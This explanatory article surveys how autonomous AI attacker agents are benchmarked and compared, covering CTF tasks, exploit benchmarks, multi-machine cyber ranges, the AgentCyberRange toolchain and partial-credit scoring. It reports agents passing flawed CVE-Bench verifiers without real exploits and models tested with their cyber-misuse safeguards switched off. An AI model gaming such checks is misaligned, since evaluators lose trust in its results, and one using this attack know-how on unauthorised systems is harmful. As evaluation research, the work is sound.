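# Benchmarking and comparing autonomous attacker agents

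## What is an attacker agent, and what does a benchmark of one measure?

An attacker agent is an AI system that breaks into computer systems with little or no human help. It consists of a model and a scaffold. The model, nearly always a large language model, takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the output to the model, manages the model's memory and controls when the attempt stops. A benchmark is a common set of practice targets and scoring rules that researchers use to compare agents.

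Penetration testing is older than attacker agents. In a penetration test, an organisation authorises security specialists to attack its systems and report what they find. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes evaluators who imitate real attacks, and notes that most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one. Language models were first used in this work in 2023, as advisers. PentestGPT, an influential early system, suggested what to try next, and a person typed the commands and relayed the output. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces through 81 papers how later systems removed the need for that person by giving the model tools to call, feedback from the target and a memory that lasts through the attack.

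### One run, step by step

An attacker agent works in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the current state, and the model outputs a command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result, and the model outputs the next command based on that result. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or exhausts its budget, which is the limit on steps, tokens (the units of text a model processes), time or money. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes the cycle as observe, plan, act. Its agent operates from a single attack machine and starts with little more than the address of the entry point. It has no map of the network behind that point.

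The details of the loop affect an agent's score. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the agent that came with Cybench, a widely used benchmark. The agent was limited to 15 steps, and its memory held only the original instructions and the last three exchanges. By step six, it could no longer see what it had learned at step two unless the model had repeated it in a later reply. A low score for such an agent is partly due to its limited memory.

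In an invented example, the practice network has three machines: a public web server, a file server behind it, and a database server that only the file server can reach. The organisers have hidden a flag on the database server, a secret string that proves the attack succeeded if the agent captures it. The agent receives the web server's address and instructions to retrieve the flag.

The agent first checks what the web server offers and finds an outdated application. It tries a publicly known weakness in that application and gets an error. The model reads the error, corrects its command and tries again, and the agent can now run commands on the web server. This is the foothold, the first access an attacker gains inside a target network. Using this access to reach more machines and gain higher privileges is called post-exploitation. The agent looks around, finds a stored password, uses it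 to enter the file server, and from there reads the flag off the database server and submits it. A verifier, the program that checks whether an agent achieved what it reports, compares the submitted string with the original and records a 1. If the agent had got stuck on the file server, most benchmarks would have recorded a 0, the same score as for an agent that never got past the web server.

Security specialists can describe steps like these using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE has kept since 2013 and compiles mainly from public reports of real intrusions. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page separates tactics, the "why" of an action, from techniques, the "how". For example, extracting credentials from a particular store on a machine is a technique for the tactic of getting hold of credentials. The current MITRE list for company networks has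 15 tactics. In the invented run, checking the web server from outside is Reconnaissance, breaking into it is Initial Access, looking around inside is Discovery, finding the password is Credential Access, moving to the file server is Lateral Movement and taking the flag is Collection. MITRE updates the catalogue as attackers change their methods, and its *Updates* (2026) page lists new techniques that involve AI in version 20, released on 13 October 2026.

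ATT&CK is a catalogue, not a method of attack. Its tactics have no fixed order, a single intrusion need not include all of them, and an attacker who knew the whole list would still have to work out what to do next. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, point out that benchmark designers often label their tasks with ATT&CK or a similar scheme but do not show how much of the attacker's craft those tasks cover. A benchmark whose tasks touch nine of the 15 tactics does not cover 60% of attacking, because there is no agreed list of everything attacking involves.

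### What the main kinds of test can show

Security quizzes are the easiest tests to run, but they are a poor guide to how well a model can attack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combined knowledge tests with practical exercises. The models scored around 70% on the knowledge questions but 20–40% in contests where each side attacks the other's machines while defending its own. Researchers have to let an agent act to learn whether it can attack. Surveys classify these practical tests differently, but four kinds cover most of them.

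**Capture the flag (CTF)** exercises began as training and competition for people. Each task has a secret string, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable program, file or server, and submitting that string solves the task. Cybench takes 40 such tasks from four competitions and rates each one's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it took, which ranges from 2 minutes to 25 hours. Because difficulty varies so widely, an average score can depend as much on the share of easy tasks as on the agent's ability.

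CTF tasks are easy to repeat and mark, and they show whether an agent can use a specific technique. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing, describes them as close to static puzzles because they hardly test whether an agent can plan a complete attack. Happe and Cito note that CTF collections include forensics and reverse engineering, whereas working penetration testers mostly look for misconfigured systems and known vulnerabilities. The organisers also do part of the attacker's job by giving the agent a target they know is breakable.

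**Reproduction of known vulnerabilities.** These benchmarks use flaws from real software. CyberGym contains 1,507, from 188 open-source projects. In its main setting, the agent receives the program's source code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The grader runs that input on both the unrepaired and repaired versions. To pass, the input must crash only the unrepaired one, which makes accidental success unlikely. An agent that passes can turn a description into a working demonstration of the flaw, but it may not be able to take over the program, because crashing software is much easier than controlling it.

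**Exploit development.** An exploit is an attack that uses a flaw to gain something, typically the ability to run the attacker's own code. ExploitGym starts roughly where CyberGym stops. The agent gets the vulnerable program, the description and an input that causes the crash, and must go from that crash to running its own code, which is the only way to reach the flag. According to Yan, Anthropic's Claude Mythos did this on 157 of 898 tasks with two hours for each, and on 45 when the testers turned on the standard protections that production software would have.

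ExploitBench shows the gap between triggering a flaw and gaining control through it, using the same 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It scores five levels, from reaching the faulty code to full control. The publicly available models tested included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Most of them could trigger the flaws, but none gained full control. Mythos Preview, then a research preview, gained full control on 18 of the flaws. A benchmark that only tested whether a model could cause a crash would have scored these models much closer together. Newer models have since outperformed all of them.

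**Multi-machine ranges.** A cyber range is an isolated network of practice machines. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* leaflet describes it as a simulated version of an organisation's network, systems and applications, in which people can train safely and legally. Benchmarks that use ranges can test an agent's post-exploitation across several machines. MHBench has 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, ten of them modelled on real incidents such as the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. It records whether an agent captured at least one critical asset, in how many attempts it did so, and what share of all critical assets it captured over all its attempts. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds decoys and host defences to some of its networks.

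Ranges come closest to a real intrusion, but they are laborious to build, so there are few of them. In their survey, He and colleagues consider the numbers too small for reliable statistical comparison between agents. They add that success rates under 10% make agents hard to tell apart. Success rates are no longer that low everywhere, since Yan reports an agent that captured a critical asset in 37 of MHBench's 40 networks. A failure on a range is also hard to interpret. An agent that never reaches the database may be bad at breaking in, searching or remembering what it found, and the final score is the same in each case. A failed CTF task narrows down the cause much better.

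Across all four kinds, what the organisers tell the agent can matter more than the type of task. Researchers distinguish zero-day settings, in which the vulnerability is not yet publicly known and the agent gets no description of it, from one-day settings, in which it is public but many systems remain unpatched. In a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 real vulnerabilities when it had the public description and 7% when it did not. The first figure mainly measures how well the model exploits a flaw that somebody else has found, while the second also measures how well it finds the flaw.

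### What researchers have measured in practice

Happe and Cito reviewed how researchers use such tests in 19 papers from 2023 to May 2025. Each paper presented a prototype that used a language model to attack and evaluated it on a documented set of targets. Two of the papers concern the same prototype, so there are 18 prototypes. The benchmarks ranged from one task to 200, with a median of 15, and all but two targeted one machine at a time.

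Most studies rested on a handful of runs per model at best. Happe and Cito report a range of one to six, with an average of 4.6, though their own overview also lists one prototype with ten runs and leaves the number blank for four others. With five runs, one lucky attempt is the difference between two successes and three. Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs of at least 32 steps each, but they derived these minimums from the averages of existing practice. Meeting them therefore doesn't guarantee that five runs can separate two similar agents.

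All the studies tracked binary success, meaning whether the agent completed the task. Six of the 18 prototypes' evaluations also tracked intermediate steps, but they had no common definition of a step. In the survey by He and colleagues, which runs to June 2026, 11 of the 19 benchmarks still use plain pass or fail, or its best-of-several-attempts variant, as the main measure, and four give partial credit.

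Researchers also used different baselines, the results against which they judge their own agent. Some papers compared the agent with human testers, some with conventional scanning tools, and some with an earlier AI prototype, most often PentestGPT. Several had no baseline at all. The choice of baseline can make an agent look better than it is. Happe and Cito mention ZAP, a common web application scanner whose automatic baseline scan stops after one minute by default. Outperforming that scan doesn't show that an agent would outperform a longer one.

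The success rates in these papers therefore can't be used to rank the agents. Suppose one paper reports 67% and another 20%. The first agent may have attacked a training machine full of easy openings, and the second a company-like network. The limits in the reviewed studies ranged from 15 to 60 steps, or from 10 minutes to 48 hours, and only half of the papers stated them. The scoring rule alone could also produce the whole gap between two equally good agents. Many benchmarks count a task as solved if any one of five attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds on 20% of its attempts, independently, fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, about 0.33, so it scores 67% under that rule.

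Comparisons within one study are more reliable, since every model was usually run on the same targets with the same software. Readers still need to know what was being compared. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. The four-point difference can be attributed to the models only if everything else was the same, including the scaffold. If each model ran in its own scaffold, the comparison is still valid, but it supports a conclusion about the two complete agents rather than the models alone.

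In either case, a fair comparison must keep the target, the resources and the scoring rule the same for every agent. A fixed target means the same machines in the same starting state, with the same defences and the same information given to each agent. Fang's 87% and 7% show how much that information can affect the result. Fixed resources means the same budget and the same access to tools and the internet, so that an agent with 60 steps is not compared with one that has 15.

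The scoring rule can badly distort results, even though it looks like the easiest of the three to settle. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited eight question-answering security benchmarks, with 48,662 questions, and found that fixing faults in how the evaluation software prompts models and marks their answers could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. For an attacker agent, the rule must also specify what counts as a break-in, what evidence the verifier accepts, and how many attempts the agent gets.

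## How can different agents be made to attack the same range?

Attacker agents are hard to compare because their makers build them so differently. The coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, start with different commands, log in to different services and keep their working files in different places. An attack also changes the network, and the next agent must not be able to use access that the last one left open. AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues at Fudan University released in June 2026, is meant to address both problems. It includes a set of web applications, a set of multi-machine ranges, and a toolchain called CAGE that runs different agents against these targets.

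### The shared targets

The web track has 15 real applications, such as WordPress and the online-shop software PrestaShop. They contain 110 vulnerabilities, of which 56 are one-days, 18 are zero-days and 36 are synthetic flaws that the researchers planted. Agents have to work from outside, through the pages any visitor can reach. To test how thoroughly an agent explores, the researchers put the synthetic flaws behind ordinary, safe pages. In WordPress, for example, they removed a safety check from a function that an agent can reach only after getting into the site's administration area.

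The one-day label covers both older vulnerabilities, whose exploits an agent might be able to look up, and newer flaws that have no public exploit. The newer flaws come from Liu and colleagues, who reported their zero-days to the software's developers before using them. In some cases they waited for the fix and then entered the flaw as a one-day.

The range track has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal hosts in total. A typical network has about 20 hosts in three to seven segments, and only a few hosts connect one segment to another. The agent starts at an entry point and tries to take over as many hosts as it can. Only 43 of the 156 hosts lie on an attack path. The rest are decoys or supporting services, so the agent has to decide where to spend its effort, as an intruder in a real company would. Approved researchers can get the range files through OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench*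 page and run the same networks.

Liu and colleagues report that agents wasted many steps on hosts with nothing to exploit. AgentCyberRange can't be used to measure how much this lowers a score, because each of its networks comes in only one size. RangeBench, the benchmark that Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built in *RangeFactory*, can. Their software links known vulnerabilities into 287 three-step attack paths and places each path in four networks that differ only in the number and mix of surrounding machines, which gives 1,148 ranges.

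As the networks grew from about 7 visible machines to about 50, the success rates of the four models tested fell by roughly 10 percentage points each. The best model, Kimi-K3, went from 60.8% to 50.2%. The number of tool calls changed much more, rising by 51–74%. Some of the drop in success may be due to the one-hour limit, which the median run of two of the models reached or slightly exceeded in the largest networks.

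### One attempt, from launch to reset

Each agent in CAGE has an adapter, a small piece of software that turns the shared instructions and step budget into the command that agent expects. The adapter also handles the login and the agent's working files. No other part of the toolchain depends on which agent is running, so a researcher can add a new one by writing an adapter and preparing the agent's software, without changing the targets or the scoring.

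CAGE then creates a container for the attempt, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer. Every agent gets the same security tools in its container, with short instructions for using them. The targets run in separate containers. Once the targets are ready, CAGE gives the agent the entry point.

While the agent works, CAGE records a trace, which lists in order the agent's actions and what it observed after each. The adapter connects the agent to a proxy, a relay that logs every request to the model and every reply. This gives researchers the same kind of record for every agent, whatever the agent prints on the screen. CAGE also records why the attempt ended, for example because the agent finished, ran out of steps or failed to log in to its model. This helps researchers distinguish a failed login from an agent's failure to break in.

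A verifier looks for evidence of the attack on the target, and CAGE clears away whatever the attack has changed before the next attempt. This clearing matters because an agent could exploit leftovers from an earlier attempt. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench, a benchmark for writing graphics-processor code, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where agents could read them. On an attack range, the equivalent would be a stolen password or an open connection into the inner network.

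Inspect, evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also redirects an outside agent's model calls to a proxy, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* package supplies Claude Code and Codex ready to run in it. But a container doesn't fully isolate an agent. According to AISI's *agent bridge* documentation, some tools, including web search, run on the model provider's computers, so an agent can use them to reach the internet even if its container has no connection. Two agents in identical containers may therefore differ in what they can look up, unless the testers also block these tools.

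### Why a success must match the intended vulnerability

An agent may report a break-in that never happened, so a verifier should check for effects that only a successful attack would produce. Some tasks in CVE-Bench, an earlier benchmark of attacks on web applications, involve SQL injection, in which the attacker slips database commands into ordinary input such as a search box. For one type of SQL injection, the original verifier searched the database's log for a command that makes the database pause. Zhu and colleagues found that the command could appear in the log without the database having run it. An agent could therefore pass just by including the command's name, which inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

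Another CVE-Bench test required agents to make the application contact a forbidden server. The verifier checked only that something had contacted the server, so agents, which were on the same network, could pass by contacting it themselves. Success rates fell by 10% after Zhu and colleagues prevented this. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.0 of CVE-Bench includes fixes based on their work, and version 2.1.0 changed one of the goals from uploading a file to running code on the server. Two CVE-Bench scores may therefore come from different tests.

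AgentCyberRange's web track counts an attack as a success only if it passes two checks. For SQL injection, the researchers place a random string, known as a canary, in the database. The agent submits a short program that repeats its attack, and the verifier checks whether the program reads the canary. The verifier then checks whether the web address the program attacked matches the address of the vulnerability on the benchmark's list.

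An invented shop might have three SQL injection flaws, in its search page, order history and sales reports, that all lead to the same database. Reading the canary proves that the agent exploited one of them but not which one, so an agent that attacked the search page in three ways might get credit for all three flaws. With the address check, it gets credit for only one. The researchers also need to know which flaw an agent found to learn what kinds of flaw agents miss.

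The address check is still fairly coarse, and presumably can't distinguish two flaws of the same type in different input fields at the same address. It can also leave real discoveries unscored. In ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image and media workflows, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw that allowed an attacker to write files outside the intended folder. Liu and colleagues confirmed such finds by hand and kept them out of the score. An agent that is good at finding new vulnerabilities could therefore use its steps on them and rank below an agent that found only the listed ones.

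The range track relies on simpler evidence. The agent is instructed to leave a marker file on each host it takes over. If the task includes gaining administrator rights, the file must be in a folder that only an administrator can write to. The verifier regularly checks the hosts for these files. A marker shows that the agent could write to the host, but not how it got in, so the range track, unlike the web track, doesn't tie a success to a particular vulnerability.

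### Separating failure to find from failure to exploit

Liu and colleagues gave each agent the same tasks at three levels of information.

| Level | Web track | Range track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The entry point's address |
| 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also a map of the internal network |
| 2 | Also the type of each vulnerability | Also specific weaknesses, such as known vulnerabilities or the location of leaked passwords |

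The web levels are easier to interpret. If an agent misses a flaw at level 0 but exploits it at level 1, it had the skill to exploit the flaw but failed to find it. If it still fails at level 2, when it knows both the page and the type of flaw, searching is no longer the obstacle. The levels don't perfectly separate finding a flaw from exploiting it, because a hint also saves steps that the agent can then spend on exploitation.

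The table below shows the results for all six agents as percentages, averaged over three attempts. The Opus 4.7 figures for the range track exclude 12 attempts in which the model refused to continue.

| Model and scaffold | Web, level 0 | Web, level 1 | Web, level 2 | Ranges, level 0 | Ranges, level 1 | Ranges, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16 | 32 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 46 |
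| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 15 | 21 | 24 | 15 | 11 | 30 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 12 | 22 | 20 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 8 | 15 | 21 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8 | 15 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 3 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 with Codex led on both tracks. It exploited 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities and scored 31.7% on the ranges without hints. These figures rose to 33.0% and 46.3% at level 2.

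The range scores appear to count hosts, or markers on hosts, rather than completed networks. Every single-attempt result is a multiple of 1/41, and GPT-5.5's 31.7% matches 13 out of 41. If the scores counted completed networks, a single attempt at all eight could only produce multiples of 12.5%. GPT-5.5's score therefore doesn't mean that it compromised about a third of the networks from end to end. The best agents took nearly everything in some networks but never got past the entry point in others.

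On the web track, knowing where to look made the biggest difference. The six agents averaged 10.4% at level 0, 19.3% at level 1 and 20.4% at level 2. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mostly because they don't explore enough. As further support, they counted how many interactions it takes to reach each vulnerability from the starting page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities that were two interactions deep and 11% of those that were six deep. Deeper flaws might also be harder to exploit, which would explain some of the decline. But GPT-5.5's score doubled when it was told the addresses, so a good part of the problem must be reaching the right page.

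Exploration can't be the whole explanation, though. Even with the address and type of each vulnerability, GPT-5.5 missed two thirds of them, and the average agent missed four fifths. Many of these misses are probably failures to exploit. In other cases the agent may have run out of steps before trying, since it has 150 for a whole application regardless of how many vulnerabilities there are. The blogging system Mogu-Blog has 16, which leaves about nine steps for each.

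On the range track, the network map was of little or no use. The average was 14.8% without it and 13.9% with it. A map shouldn't make a network harder to attack, so the drop is most likely chance, and gaps of a point or two elsewhere in the table may be too. Information about specific weaknesses helped more, bringing the average to 23.0%.

Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern on RangeBench, which uses nearly the same three levels but counts only attacks that reach the final target. The map raised the success rate of each of the four models tested by 2 to 5 percentage points. Naming the vulnerable services and their known vulnerabilities, and supplying any passwords the attack needed, added another 17 to 36 points. Kimi-K3, for instance, went from 15.4% to 20.1% with the map and to 55.7% with all the information.

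Jiang and colleagues mention that the names in the hints refer to public vulnerabilities, which a model may remember from its training how to exploit. A hint would then both point to the weak spot and remind the model of the attack, so success with hints may not show that agents can exploit any weakness inside a network once somebody has found it. Hints about the planted flaws in AgentCyberRange's web track are less open to this problem, because those flaws had no public write-ups before the benchmark. Separate results for planted and public vulnerabilities at each level would help to show how much memory contributes.

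Stronger models have since overtaken all six. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models, with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, never solved it. On the separate network attack tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. AgentCyberRange's percentages therefore describe the agents of mid-2026, and its method of comparison will stay useful longer than its ranking.

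### What stays unequal

All six agents had the same targets, attack tools, and step and time limits, with matching instructions, but they did not all use the same scaffold. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Qwen-3.7-Max and Kimi-2.6 each ran in their own developer's scaffold. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have no scaffold of their own, so Liu and colleagues ran them in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models. The table therefore ranks each model in combination with its scaffold.

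A difference in scaffolds can easily be large enough to change the ranking. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) cites CHECKMATE, a penetration-testing system whose scaffold raised success by more than 20% with the same model. CHECKMATE was tested on other targets, so the figure gives only a sense of scale. If it is read as a relative gain, 20% would lift Opus 4.7's web score from 14.55% to about 17.5%, past GPT-5.5's 16.1%. Its score on the ranges would rise from 15% to 18%, still far below GPT-5.5's 31.7%. GPT-5.5's lead on the ranges is therefore better evidence of a stronger model than its lead on the web track, although neither is conclusive.

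The three models that ran in Claude Code allow a somewhat cleaner comparison. Opus 4.7 scored about six points higher than GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the web track, and three or four points higher on the ranges. Opus 4.7 may still have had an advantage, because Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code.

A scaffold designed for penetration testing doesn't necessarily do better either. Liu and colleagues gave PentestGPT-V2, a specialised agent, some range tasks that none of the six agents had solved, with the same tools, instructions and budget. It failed too. It could scan and test for weaknesses but didn't search compromised machines for passwords and other information that would get it further in. Liu and colleagues chose these few tasks because they were hard, so the result doesn't show how PentestGPT-V2 would have done overall.

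Equal limits can also affect agents unequally. On the ranges without hints, where the limit was two hours, GLM-5.1 took 111 minutes on average and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 81, so many GLM-5.1 attempts must have reached or nearly reached the limit. A slower connection to the model, which is unrelated to attacking skill, may have reduced the number of hosts it compromised. Steps aren't quite equal units of effort either. GPT-5.5 ran at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and Opus 4.7 at "max". These settings control how much a model reasons before it acts, and nobody has shown that the two companies' scales match.

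Jiang and colleagues ran four models in the same scaffold, with the same interface, instructions and tools, and limited each attempt to 300 turns and one hour. At the highest level of information, Kimi-K3 succeeded in 55.7% of attempts, GLM-5.2 in 41.2%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 36.2% and GPT-5.6-Luna in 23.5%. GPT-5.6-Luna came last on RangeBench, although another OpenAI model came first on AgentCyberRange. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, networks and scoring were all different.

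This design makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the models, but a common interface may suit one model better than another. GPT-5.6-Luna made a median of 86 tool calls, against 138 or more for the others, and stopped earlier on difficult attacks. A scaffold that pushed it to continue might have raised its score. The researchers also couldn't make every setting equal. Three models ran at a temperature of 0, which minimizes the randomness of their output, but Kimi-K3's provider didn't allow a temperature below 1.

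The shared ranges may favour one of the models being compared. Jiang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to build RangeBench, and they kept a range only if that model could complete the attack with a guide to each step. This is a sensible way to ensure that every task has a solution, but it also removes attacks that another model could perhaps carry out and DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't. To see how common these were, the researchers gave 150 of the rejected ranges to Kimi-K3 with the same guides, and it completed 12. Even with this possible advantage, DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished third of four in the main test.

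Running each model both in its maker's scaffold and in a common one would show how much the ranking depends on the scaffold. CAGE's adapters already make much of this possible, as the GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs in Claude Code show. The main obstacle is time. On the ranges without hints, the average attempt took between 80 and 111 minutes, depending on the agent, so three attempts at each of eight networks take at least 32 hours for each pairing of model and scaffold.

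## How should an attack that gets only part of the way be scored?

Long attacks are hard to complete even for an agent that is good at every step. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all required, and each succeeds or fails independently. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time completes it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the first agent scores about three times as high as the second, although its success rate at each step is only 10 percentage points higher.

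The difference is harder to see in longer attacks. With 32 steps, the two agents complete the attack 3.4% and 0.08% of the time. If each gets ten attempts, most likely neither finishes and both score 0. Counting completed steps would usually tell them apart. An agent with success rate p per step completes an average of p + p² + … + p³² steps before its first failure, which is about 8.7 for the first agent and 4.0 for the second.

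In a real attack, an agent can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others. But all-or-nothing scoring can still hide progress on long attacks. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 hosts, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on it, and the best single run reached step 22. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Under all-or-nothing scoring, all seven models released over those eighteen months would have scored zero. Scores would then have jumped when AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

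Partial credit can also change which agent ranks first. In this invented example, two agents attack five networks, each with ten milestones (intermediate results that count towards the score).

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Networks completed | Milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 23 of 50 |
| Agent B | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 of 5 | 38 of 50 |

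Agent A ranks higher on completion and agent B on milestones, and both rankings are valid. A company that wants to know how often an agent would reach its customer database should look at completion. Someone trying to anticipate next year's agents may care more about B, which got stuck at the same point in four of the five networks and might finish all five if a better model or tool got it past that point.

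### Who or what awards the credit

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) breaks CTF tasks into subtasks, which are questions with fixed answers, such as which file contains the login details. The answer to the last question is the flag. The agent gets one question at a time, with up to five steps and one answer for each, and a program compares its answer with the correct one.

This produces three scores. Unguided performance is the share of tasks the agent solves without seeing the questions. Subtask-guided performance is the share in which it finds the flag after working through the questions, and subtask performance is the average share of questions it answers correctly. Of the eight models tested, a different one led on each score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided score and GPT-4o the best subtask-guided score, both 17.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best subtask score,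 46.8%, but found the flag in only 10% of tasks, with or without the questions.

Other researchers let the agent attack undisturbed and look for milestones in its log afterwards. Happe and Cito found that researchers usually write the milestones by hand or take them from published solutions. For *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) wrote a reference solution for each of 33 tasks and derived milestones from it. GPT-4o then searched the agent's log for each milestone, and a person could correct its mistakes. This human check mattered because the agent also ran on GPT-4o.

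The agent solved 21% of the tasks and reached about 40% of the milestones in the ones it failed. The milestones also showed where it struggled. In the 11 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, it always found the target machine but then identified the vulnerable application running there only 55% of the time. When it identified the application, it picked the right ready-made exploit in 83% of cases.

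DeepRed, a benchmark described in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026), uses two models to score agents against checkpoints. These come from published solutions to ten CTF machines and include results such as recovering a password or gaining administrator rights. One model summarizes the agent's log, which is often too long to judge directly, and the other uses the summary to decide which checkpoints the agent reached.

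To test this, Al-Kaswan and colleagues had people mark 60 traces and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human raters averaged 0.78 with each other. The best pair of models, Gemini 3 Flash for the summary and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, reached 0.72 with the humans. With summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast, the same judge's agreement with the humans fell to −0.26, which is worse than chance, so a benchmark author who checked only the judge could easily miss a problem caused by the summaries.

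The best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the weakest reached 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent had taken full control of any of the ten machines, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given every agent zero. Because the researchers set a price limit, the figures don't measure the best models of the time. The middle of the field also can't be ranked, because four models averaged between 20% and 22% while their individual results ranged from 14% to 27%.

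*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides its five levels into 16 capabilities and tests each one with a program instead of an AI judge. To prove that it can read a protected part of memory, for instance, an attack must return a random number that the grader has just put there. The grader repeats the test three times with fresh values, and the attack has to pass every time. This caught 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none of them earned credit.

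The table covers five of the nine models and shows how many of the 41 flaws each one took to each level. The sandbox is a barrier inside Chrome's V8 engine that is meant to contain the damage from such flaws.

| Level | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 16 |
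| Some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Some access beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full control | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got much further than Kimi K2.6, but the two would be tied if only full control counted. The ranking of Gemini and GPT-5.5 also depends on which stage is counted. GPT-5.5 triggered more flaws, Gemini gained some control inside the sandbox on more of them, and only GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox. GPT-5.5 gained full control on one flaw in a separate test that used Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

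These counts are somewhat generous because they combine the best results of three runs, and within a run an agent keeps credit for a capability even if its later submissions no longer show it. An agent could therefore get credit for reading memory in one submission and writing to it in another without ever combining the two in a working attack.

### When the list of steps doesn't fit the attack

A list of milestones is usually written for one route, but an attack can take different routes. An agent might get into a file server with a stolen password or through a flaw in the server's software. If "find the password" is on the list, the agent that used the flaw misses a point even though its attack was equally good.

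Al-Kaswan and colleagues say that each of their ten machines has a single solution path, and they saw no alternative routes in the traces they marked by hand. For machines with several routes, they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route. This is practical for a small CTF machine, but a network with dozens of hosts may have too many routes to write a list for each.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) uses eleven general milestones, some on parallel paths, and people decide which ones an agent has reached. A person can recognise a route that nobody planned for, but manual scoring is slow. Even with practice, DeepRed's raters needed up to an hour per trace. At that rate, scoring one agent's single attempt at each of the 120 targets in the 2025 study could take 120 hours.

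A list of milestones can also be too specific about method. An agent can obtain the same password by hand or with an automated tool, so Gioacchini and colleagues tried to word their milestones generally. But one of their example milestones names a particular scanning program. An agent that found the machine with a different program would get credit only if GPT-4o, or the person checking its output, ignored that detail.

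The usual reply is that a milestone should be defined by the result the agent achieved, not the command it used. DeepRed's judge, ExploitBench's tests and the marker files that agents leave on hosts in AgentCyberRange all work this way. I think this handles differences in commands, but only partly handles branching attack paths.

Some results, such as finding a password, occur on only some successful routes, so an agent that gets in another way never achieves them. The safest milestones are results that every successful route must produce, such as access to the machine that holds the data. Using only these makes the score coarser because there are fewer of them.

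It would also help to give full marks for any completed attack, even if the agent skipped steps. In one Cybench example, GPT-4o failed to name the file containing the flaw and scored four out of five on the subtasks, but it still captured the flag. But an agent can also reach a milestone, such as a flag, by a lucky guess.

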